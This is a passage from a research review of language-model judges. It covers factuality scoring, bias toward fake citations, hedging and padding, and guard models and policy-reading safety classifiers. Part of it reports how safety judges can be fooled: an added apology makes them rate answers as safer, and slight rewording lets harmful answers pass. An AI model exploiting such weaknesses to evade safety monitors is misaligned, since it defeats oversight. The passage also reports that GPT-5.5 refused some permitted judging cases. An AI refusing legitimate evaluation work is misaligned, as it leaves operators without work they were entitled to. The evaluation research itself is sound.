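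Neither precision formula penalises an answer for leaving things out. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, therefore added recall in a method called DeCE, which extracts a list of required points from an expert's reference answer:

recall = required points covered / all required points

Suppose a model explains European winters like this: "In winter, Europe tilts away from the Sun, so the sunlight comes in lower and the days are shorter. The Earth is also farthest from the Sun in January." An expert's reference lists five required points, and the answer covers the first three.

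| Claim in the answer | Supported? | Required point in the reference | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe tilts away from the Sun in winter | yes | Tilt of the Earth's axis | yes |
| The sunlight comes in lower | yes | Lower angle of the light | yes |
| The days are shorter | yes | Shorter days | yes |
| The Earth is farthest from the Sun in January | no | Light spread over a larger area | no |
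| | | Distance from the Sun is not the cause | no |

Precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The two numbers show the developer that the answer contains one false claim and omits two points. To combine them, Yu and colleagues use F2, which gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

For this answer, F2 is 0.625.

The automated version of FActScore estimated a model's average score with an error below 2%. Its error rate on single claims could be higher, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average.

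Checking dozens of claims separately takes a lot of work, and much recent research tries to reduce it. FaStFact, another method that *ElementCheck* describes, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips some searches when the model is confident. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to group claims, search for evidence and reuse what it finds across the whole answer. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) first relies on memory, searches the web if it is unsure, and gives no verdict if it is still unsure. These shortcuts depend on how well the judge's confidence matches its accuracy, because a judge that is confident but wrong will skip the search.

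### One overall score or many small verdicts

The simpler alternative is to ask the judge to assess factuality in a single prompt. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, instructs the judge to choose the more factually accurate of two responses and to ignore their length.

Gharsallah and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 questions typed into Google. Each question had a correct answer and four versions with more and more factual errors. Every method could consult the reference. A perfect method would rank the five versions in the right order, giving a Kendall's τ of −1 between the factuality score and the level of error.

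| Method | Model | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Prometheus 2 (7B) | −.70 | −.62 |
| Single prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | −.86 | −.74 |
| Claims, checked by a small classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −.94 | −.83 |
| Claims, checked by Ragas | GPT-4o-mini | −.95 | −.87 |

Claim-by-claim checking did better than a single prompt, even with the same language model. The 2025 experiments used models that were modest even then, so a current judge with a single prompt might come closer.

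The test also favours methods that count claims, because it defines the level of error by how many facts the researchers changed. One question asks from whom the United States won its independence. The first three damaged versions get dates and other details wrong but still mention British rule, and only the last changes this to Spanish rule. A judge that scored mainly on whether the question was answered correctly could reasonably give the first three similar scores, but it would do worse on the test as a result.

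Yu and colleagues report a larger advantage for DeCE on legal questions. Its F2 correlated with the F2 from experts' judgments at .78, while a single 0-to-4 score from the same language model correlated at .35. But the experts' F2 combines precision and recall in the same way as DeCE's, which makes agreement easier, and it would be easier still if the experts marked the same list of required points. RAGChecker also splits answers into claims but reached only .38, so splitting can't be the whole reason for DeCE's advantage. The list of points that a lawyer considers essential probably contributed a lot.

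### What gets lost between the claims

Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove what makes it false. "European winters are cold because the Earth's distance from the Sun changes" might become two claims, that European winters are cold and that the distance changes. Both are true, but the split leaves out the false causal link between them. A claim such as "the days are shorter" is also hard to check without knowing where and when. DnDScore is meant to supply this missing context by rewriting each claim to include it, and *TriQua* (2026) is another attempt to reconcile small claims with context.

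Padding an answer with trivial true claims also raises its precision. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps the original assumption that all claims are equally important. If the answer about winter also mentioned that the Sun is a star, the Earth is a planet, Europe is a continent and winter is a season, seven of its eight claims would be true. Precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.875, even though the answer would still contain the false claim and recall would stay at 0.60.

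A model can get even higher precision by saying less. An answer consisting only of "The days are shorter in winter" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.20. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures precision and not recall, and that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or often declining to answer. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and these did not count towards its score.

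Adding recall catches omissions, but only if someone has written a good reference. An incomplete reference also distorts precision. Yu and colleagues note that lawyers can often cite several valid authorities for the same point, so a correct citation may look unsupported because the expert who wrote the reference chose a different one.

### The same facts in a different style

Claim-by-claim checking should make tone matter less, since thanks and offers of a diagram contain nothing to check, but wording can still affect the scores. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores from specialised support classifiers. Prompted language models were less affected.

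*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that style affects judges that grade a whole answer at once. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing the facts. Every judge had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the response was correct. On correct answers written by GPT-4, the added phrases lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.7% to 73.7% and Llama 3 8B's from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%, because it tended to favour answers with such phrases. Human accuracy barely changed, at 87.3% on the original answers and 87.0% on the hesitant ones. Confident phrases affected GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B much less than hesitant ones did.

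More recent judges still have trouble with fake citations. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the wrong answer in each pair more impressive and the correct one less so, then asked three models to choose the factually correct answer. For example, one wrong answer cited an invented 2021 paper for the false claim that phones die if charged past 100%. The table shows how often each judge still chose the correct answer.

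| Style of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional layout | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Fake citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Fake citations, with a warning in the prompt | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |

The study gives no results for the same pairs before restyling, so the errors could in principle come from gaps in the model's knowledge. But the pairs with confident wording and the pairs with fake citations came from the same set of questions. If the two groups are about equally hard, Claude Opus 4.6 usually had the knowledge to judge correctly, and the fake citations caused errors about a fifth of the time.

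The warning probably helped less than it appears to in the table. It told judges that citations don't make an answer more correct and that a casual answer may be right. In this test the casual answer was always right, so a judge would also have improved if it had simply started penalizing citations. A fair test would include pairs in which the correct answer has the citations.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added fake citations to either of two answers. They asked judges including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an overall verdict on six criteria, one of them accuracy. The judges penalised an answer for fake citations, even when it was the better one. They also penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded, and emotional tone affected their verdicts as strongly as it had affected those of the 2024 judges. These results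 don't isolate factuality, but they suggest that no fixed correction for citations or length will work for every judge.

Length can help a wrong answer with some judges. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers, then either polished both the correct and the wrong answer or padded the wrong one to twice its length. On a set of difficult pairs, Llama 3.3 70B judged both the plain and polished versions correctly 73.9% of the time, but both the plain and padded versions only 32.2% of the time. If both figures cover the same pairs, padding turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in at least 41.7% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% on both measures.

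There is less evidence about what reduces these effects. Giving judges a reference doesn't remove them, since the judges that marked down hesitant answers all had one. Having the judge criticise its first verdict and choose again helped somewhat, raising Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy when fake citations were present from 78.8% to 84.4%. In one case, the model identified a cited paper as fraudulent but still defended choosing the answer that cited it, because that answer addressed the question more directly. Search should help when the judge lacks the relevant facts, but the FELM result concerns finding errors and doesn't show whether search makes a judge less sensitive to style.

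### How accurate the judges are

Small specialised models have been competitive for some time at checking whether text agrees with a document. Gharsallah and colleagues cite MiniCheck, a 2024 model with 770 million parameters, which matched GPT-4's accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark at about a four-hundredth of the cost. General-purpose judges have had more trouble with whole summaries. GPT-4 judged only 72.0% of those in HaluEval correctly.

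Judging truth is harder without a reference. Li and colleagues tested seven judges on the knowledge questions of JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct and guessing gives 50% accuracy. They also used JudgeBench-Pro, whose pairs contain features designed to mislead judges.

| Judge | JudgeBench, knowledge | JudgeBench-Pro, knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 67.1% |
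| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.8% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 22.9% |

The best of these models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. Still, the second column shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how well it resists misleading features. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.5 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash on the ordinary pairs but 33.5 points behind on the misleading ones.

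A judge that is good at spotting false claims may still miss omissions. On a separate set of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 80.8% of the time when the worse answer contained an invented fact, but only 36.7% of the time when it left out an important qualification. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker judges overall, did best on omissions, with 56.7%. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 30 omission pairs, but even the best result was not much better than guessing. When a missing warning or exception matters, a single factuality prompt is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answer against a list of required points.

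## Judging toxicity and harm alone

Toxicity and harm are hard to judge mainly because they are hard to define, not because judges lack knowledge. People who agree on every fact about an answer can still disagree about whether it is toxic, harmful or against the rules.

### Rude, harmful or against the rules

Toxicity concerns wording, and an answer is toxic if it is rude, insulting or hateful. Harm concerns content, and an answer is harmful if it could lead to someone getting hurt or help someone do wrong. A policy breach is a violation of a written rule, which can be about anything. Three answers to the question about winter show the difference:

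| Answer | Toxic | Harmful | Breaks a school's rule against recommending products |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your half of the planet tilts away from the Sun, you idiot." | yes | no | no |
| "Good question! Look straight at the Sun at noon and you'll see how low it is." | no | yes | no |
| "Your half of the planet tilts away from the Sun. A SunnyDay lamp helps with the dark evenings." | no | no | yes |

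*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply contains no rude words but breaks the paper's rule against helping people plan crimes. If a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources breaks another rule, even if it is entirely supportive. A judge that scored only tone would pass both replies.

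Llama Guard's original category for hate covers slurs and hostility towards people because of characteristics such as race or religion, so "you idiot" falls outside it. The "unethical acts" category in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explicitly includes insults. A judge that correctly applied one definition would therefore get such insults wrong on a test set labelled under the other.

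The Qwen3Guard results show how large this effect can be. The model labels texts safe, unsafe or controversial. Users choose between strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode, which counts them as safe. The table shows F1 for the 8-billion-parameter version on user messages from four test sets.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
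| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |

Both columns use the same model and texts. Moving the borderline cases from one class to the other raises F1 by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis.

The choice of mode also affects the ranking of models. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English test sets, using whichever mode did better on each. A rival model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averages 87.0, slightly above strict mode alone (86.2) and loose mode alone (86.3). A developer who knows which definition a product needs can pick a mode in advance, but would match the 90.0 average only by picking the better mode for every test set.

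### Three ways to receive a criterion

| Type of judge | Where the criterion comes from | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with fixed labels | Labelled examples in training | Collect new labels and retrain |
| Guard model | A list of categories in the prompt, usually the one from training | Edit the list, within limits |
| Policy-reading model | A policy that the user writes | Rewrite the policy |

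A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, because it is never given the policy itself, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and can be very accurate, but they can assign only the labels their developers chose. Inan and colleagues note that Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, focuses on toxicity and has no category for illegal weapons.

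Llama Guard was an early guard model, a language model that screens messages to and from a chatbot. Its prompt contains a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any violated categories. To score a single category, a developer includes only that category in the prompt.

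Inan and colleagues trained the model to follow the list. In some training examples, they removed every category that the text violated from the list and changed the correct label to "safe". The same text could therefore be unsafe under one list and safe under another, so the model had to use the list to label both correctly. They also shuffled the category numbers to stop the model from memorising them.

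Even so, the categories are not fully separate, because criminal planning is defined to include only texts that fit none of the others.

Some models take a policy as input along with the text to be judged. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, reasons about how the policy applies to the text and then gives a verdict. The policy doesn't have to concern safety. In OpenAI's examples, a gaming forum wants to find posts about cheating and a review site wants to find fake reviews. In March 2026, OpenAI added a set of ready-made policies for products used by teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

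*OpenGuardrails* (2025) also lets each request specify which categories to detect and how sensitive the detector should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. *AdaGuard* (2026) prompts the model to check each numbered policy independently, although such instructions did little to stop older general-purpose judges from confusing criteria.

### Changing the policy and checking the verdict

When a judge reads a written policy, a researcher can directly test whether the criterion controls the verdict by keeping the text the same and changing only the policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran this test on records of AI agents' actions. They gave general-purpose judges a strict policy and then a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict policy might forbid "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations".

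They also reworded a policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. Judges sometimes change their verdicts when given the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted this random variation from the second column.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% |
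| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% |

All but one of the 516 changes in the first column were from unsafe to safe, as they should be. The most disruptive rewrite only moved the exceptions to the front of the policy, and it changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond random variation.

In Weng and colleagues' figures, the real change had more than four times the effect of the empty rewrites even for Gemini 3 Flash, the worst case. The figures therefore don't support their conclusion that the judges react to both with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than when it saw the same prompt twice, so the changes after rewrites look like random variation. Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate it as fragile because 31% of its changed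 verdicts came from equivalent rewrites on clear-cut cases.

The direction of the changes shows that the judges use the policy, but not that they changed the right verdicts. A judge that called everything safe under the lenient policy would also change its verdicts only in the expected direction.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) used a more precise test in *LPG*. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe".

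| Judge | F1 with the full policy | Verdict became safe without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 55.1 | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6 | 36% |

Qwen3-4B probably has an advantage here, since its low F1 suggests that it rarely flagged anything. The fairer comparison is between the other two, which did about equally well with the full policy. DynaGuard-8B is a guard model trained to read policies, yet it usually still called the conversation unsafe after the rule was removed. The general-purpose model with reasoning usually stopped calling it unsafe. DynaGuard-8B was also more sensitive to the order of the rules, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers shuffled them.

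A developer can easily check whether a judge follows the written policy it is given by deleting one rule and rescoring the texts that broke only that rule. If the judge still flags them, it is applying a standard of safety other than the policy.

In the largest test of this kind, *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight prompts. Nearly every image was acceptable under some policies and not under others. For example, a picture from a medical textbook may suit a site for medical education but not one for families. The paper's policy shift score gives credit only when the model handles such a change of policy correctly.

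| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner's F1 is slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, but its policy shift score is close to zero. If half the cases are violations, a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 67, so a model can get a respectable F1 without using the policy.

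PolicyShiftGuard-7B shows that training can teach a guard model to follow a policy. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 4.8. The researchers trained it on pairs that had the same image but opposite correct verdicts, with a loss that is zero only when the model rates the image clearly more unsafe under the policy that forbids it:

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(unsafe | forbidding policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

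where s is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" and m is the required margin. The skill carried over only partly to policies of a kind it had not seen in training. There its accuracy was 69.9%, against 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 90.0% for people, although its policy shift score was still the highest.

### Apologies, keywords and other shortcuts

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 models from 2023 and 2024. They added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged, so the chatbot claimed to refuse and then answered anyway. Each judge had to choose the safer version or declare a tie, which was always the correct verdict.

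The table shows how often the judge preferred the altered version minus how often it preferred the original, in percentage points.

| Judge | Apology added | Fake source added | Friendly offer of more help added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −10 | −14 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −4 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −16 | +10 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | −3 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | −4 |

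GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic version safer, even though that version contained everything in the original. Agreement with human labels did not reveal this bias. The larger models generally agreed better with those labels, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were the two judges most influenced by an apology.

The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. In those comparisons, adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised its share of wins by up to 15 points. The order of the answers mattered more, shifting the result by up to 29 points.

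A panel of three judges with opposing biases reduced these effects but did not remove them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking more specific questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of asking which answer is safer.

There is less evidence that useful answers get better safety verdicts. The closest test is the friendly offer of help, which moved most judges by 10 points or less, in both directions. But this polite closing line doesn't make an answer more useful, so a judge might be unaffected by it and still rate useful answers as safer.

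These judges are old, and later ones may rely less on apologies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites another study, in which slightly rewording harmful answers led earlier safety judges to accept up to 100% of them. The paper concludes that such judges rely on rough proxies for safety, such as whether the chatbot refused.

More recent models take shortcuts too. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors that current general-purpose models make when checking conversations against written rules. A common error is to match keywords without checking who made a claim or whether the speaker rejected it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated statements that the chatbot had quoted or denied as ones the chatbot endorsed. A judge that makes this error might flag a chatbot for explaining why looking at the Sun is dangerous.

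A judge may also rate a correct refusal as unsafe. Weng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refused a clearly illegal request. With the original policy, the judge called the agent's behaviour unsafe every time, but it called the behaviour safe after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy.

### Rare harm and invented differences

Current chatbots seldom produce harmful answers. The Qwen Team had to use models without safety training to generate enough unsafe examples. Most test sets therefore contain a far larger share of harmful texts than real products do, which makes judges look better than they will perform in use.

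Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set where half the answers are harmful, 95% of its flags are correct and its F1 is 0.92. In a product where 1% of answers are harmful, the same judge catches 9 of the 10 harmful answers in every 1,000 and wrongly flags about 50 harmless ones. Only 15% of its flags are then correct, and its F1 falls to 0.26.

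Some of the variation between published scores may come from this. *PolicyMem* (2026) includes results for one guard model, Nemotron-Safety-Reasoning, on five test sets with different categories. Its F1 on unsafe answers ranges from 0.72 to 0.94. On the set where that score is lowest, its F1 on safe answers is the highest of the five, at 0.95, as expected if unsafe answers are scarce there.

Pairwise comparison adds a further problem, because most pairs of answers are equally safe. Annotators called 94.6% of the PRIMEAPE pairs a tie on safety. A judge that has to pick a winner must then invent a difference in nearly every pair, and whatever shortcut it uses will decide the result. If t is the share of ties, b the share of ties that the judge gives to model A, and w the share of real differences that it decides in A's favour, then

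A's share of wins = t × b + (1 − t) × w

Suppose the two answers are equally safe in 95% of pairs, and model B's answer is safer in 60% of the rest. The judge gets every real difference right, but it picks model A in 54% of the ties because A apologises a little more. A's share of wins is then 0.95 × 0.54 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.533, so the less safe model comes out ahead.

Allowing ties doesn't fully solve this. The judges in the apology test could have declared a tie every time, but many did not. When few answers fail a criterion, it is probably better to grade each answer separately with a yes/no question and compare how many answers from each model fail. Small biases then matter less, because an apology changes the count only if it changes the judge's verdict from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

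The human labels are also uncertain. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges matched the majority of three trained annotators on only 62% to 71% of pairs overall and fewer than 60% of self-harm pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm, because the annotators had a detailed rubric and examples that the judges did not have.

A majority vote also hides cases on which people reasonably disagree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that disagreement about contested labels such as hate speech carries information, and that judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. Replacing several annotators with several judges could therefore make a disputed label look settled. Still, in Weng and colleagues' test, pairs of judges applying the same policy to the same records gave the same verdict on only 63% to 88% of them. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label keeps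 borderline cases visible.

### Specialised and general-purpose judges on the same tests

In 2024, GPT-4 did much better on ToxicChat and SALAD-Bench than judges fine-tuned for general evaluation. Models trained specifically for safety score much closer to current general-purpose models. The table combines F1 scores from the Qwen Team with those in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

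| Model | Type | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | general-purpose | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general-purpose | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | policy-reading | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | policy-reading | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | guard model | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | guard model | 53.8 | 79.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | guard model | 51.3 | 73.5 |

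An 8-billion-parameter guard model given the right definition did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on both sets. The differences between the top models are small, and the two companies used different prompts. OpenAI also published the Moderation set and judged it with its own internal policies, which probably helped its models. Both sets consist of user messages, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these models judge answers.

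General-purpose models have an advantage when policies are longer. Zhang and colleagues gave each judge a conversation and a policy averaging 16 to 33 rules, and asked for the exact set of rules the conversation broke. The policies had three levels of difficulty. At the first, each rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in terms of an invented framework, so familiar ideas of safety don't help. The researchers also had some judges check one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out.

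| Judge and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

One wrong rule makes the whole set count as wrong, so GPT-5.5's score of 54.0% on policies of about 16 rules would mean it judged about 96% of single rules correctly if errors were independent. Language models also wrote the conversations and voted on the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled, so some of the labels they didn't check are probably wrong.

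When it saw one rule at a time, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 on separate rules. Its main weakness was keeping track of many rules at once. GPT-5.5 did worse on separate rules when it saw them one at a time. It improved only when the rules had exceptions, and in that case the researchers had already done part of the work when they prepared the policy. The case for separate calls is therefore again stronger for the weaker judge.

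Safety training can stop general-purpose models from judging toxicity and harm, a problem specific to this criterion. When given whole policies, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the cases, compared with 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. The researchers left these cases out of the scores, but an operator would have to send them to another judge or a person.

OpenAI tested its own models on several policies at once, counting a text as correct only if the model gave the right verdict under every policy in the prompt. The specialised model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, got 46.3% of texts right, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was made from. Its 14-point lead over gpt-oss-120b presumably comes from the extra training.

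When the definition of harm is fixed, an older kind of judge, the trained classifier, may still be the best choice. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes. Its internal system therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select texts that might be a problem, and a model that reads the policy examines only those. This costs less, but the second model never checks harmful text that the classifiers miss.

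## Helpfulness and the overall verdict

Helpfulness is the hardest criterion to isolate because most definitions of it include parts of the others, whereas a written policy can define harm without mentioning any other quality. If a helpful answer must be correct, the judge has to check the facts first and can make every mistake a factuality judge makes. If the definition leaves out accuracy, the judge scores how useful the answer would be if it were true, so a detailed but false answer can get full marks.

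### Definitions in use

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate human votes on helpfulness and harm. In some conversations, workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Because the votes come from different conversations, they can't show whether the more helpful of two replies was also the more harmful.

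In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), people compared the same two answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, so an answer could win on one and lose on the other. A reward model was trained on the helpfulness votes and a cost model on the harmlessness votes. Training the language model then raised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset from Nvidia, has human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Errors make an answer less helpful as well as less correct, which probably explains much of the close correlation between the helpfulness and correctness ratings in its successor, HelpSteer2.

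*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models developed mainly at Swiss universities. The paper's helpfulness rubric makes the overlap explicit. Answers with errors get 1 or 2, however comprehensive they are, and accurate answers get 3 to 5, depending on how informative they are. On this scale, the polite but false answer about winter should get at most 2. The correct but insulting one should get at least 3, since the rubric doesn't cover tone.

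*Style Outweighs Substance* defines helpfulness in two ways. When language models do the judging, it treats completeness, style and conciseness as measures of helpfulness, and counts correctness towards honesty. In tests with known answers, it measures helpfulness by how well a model follows instructions.

| Definition | Where correctness comes in | Where harm comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Each voter decides | Votes on other conversations |
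| Safe RLHF | Each voter decides | A second vote on the same answers |
| HelpSteer | Separate rating, but also affects helpfulness | No rating |
| Apertus 1.5 | Separates scores of 1–2 from 3–5 | No rating |
| Style Outweighs Substance, judged criteria | Separate criterion | Separate criterion |

The best definition of helpfulness depends on which other scores the user collects. Someone who already has a reliable factuality score learns more from a helpfulness score that leaves out accuracy, while someone who will act on the helpfulness score alone needs it to include accuracy.

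### What the overall verdict follows

Many evaluations skip these definitions and ask only which answer is better overall, so the judge must decide how much each quality counts. *Style Outweighs Substance* examined how judges do this. Four judges compared models' answers with GPT-4's on the same five criteria as in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, then gave an overall verdict, with no weights specified in the prompt. The models being compared with GPT-4 were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B with different further training.

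The researchers calculated each model's average score on every criterion and correlated it with the model's overall score. The table shows the average correlation across the four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | .999 |
| Completeness | .963 |
| Correctness | .881 |
| Safety | .727 |
| Conciseness | .114 |

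The paper concludes that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. But a correlation across models is a poor measure of weight, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Suppose the overall score depends only on correctness and style, with weights c and s, and both scores vary equally between models. If the two correlate at r, then

correlation of overall score with style = (s + c × r) / √(s² + c² + 2 × s × c × r)

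If correctness and style correlate at r = .9, and correctness counts four times as much as style in the overall score (c = 0.8, s = 0.2), the overall score correlates with style at .94 and with correctness at above .99. The overall score can therefore correlate strongly with style even when style has a small weight.

The order of the figures is more informative. The figure for style was higher than the one for correctness, the reverse of the example, so the ranking of models followed the style scores more closely. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, since a judge's general impression may have determined both the style scores and the verdict. Style was also the last criterion in the prompt, so a judge that kept to the order assessed style just before giving its overall verdict and may have anchored on that assessment.

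The safety correlation of .73 isn't low, but it is easy to misread because most models had nearly identical safety scores. Whatever its weight, a criterion affects a ranking only if the models differ on it. One benchmark question is about building a chatbot that reads PDF files, which gives a model little opportunity to be unsafe. The overall scores on such questions contain almost no information about safety, and we can't tell from them how a judge would treat a dangerous answer.

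A second experiment in the paper gives better evidence because the researchers changed all of the top-scoring model's answers in the same way and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Drop in the overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differ greatly in size. In the published example, the factual error reverses one piece of advice in a long plan, while the sarcastic version, which was meant to be as rude and jeering as possible, mocks the user in almost every line. Shortening also removed tips and commentary, so some of that loss may reflect reduced completeness. Even so, 13% is a small penalty for an important error in every answer.

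The paper also compares overall verdicts with tests that have known answers. After one Llama 3 model was trained further on preference data, the overall score a GPT-4 judge gave it rose from 18.0 to 40.8. The model's average rose from 36.6% to 38.5% on tests of instruction following and from 43.9% to 48.9% on tests of safety, but fell from 23.6% to 21.8% on tests of knowledge. A developer who looked only at the overall verdict would have missed the loss of knowledge.

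### Perception and priority

A judge that barely penalises a false statement may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but given it little weight. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured these two stages separately in *JudgeProfile* and called them perception and prioritization. Their 21 judges are much newer than those in the 2024 experiment and include Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

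The judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For each pair, they gave an overall verdict and decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, empathy and factual accuracy. They judged each attribute in a separate request and again with the answers in reverse order, for a total of 182.7 million requests. The main analysis leaves out the two smallest models, which tended to choose the second answer.

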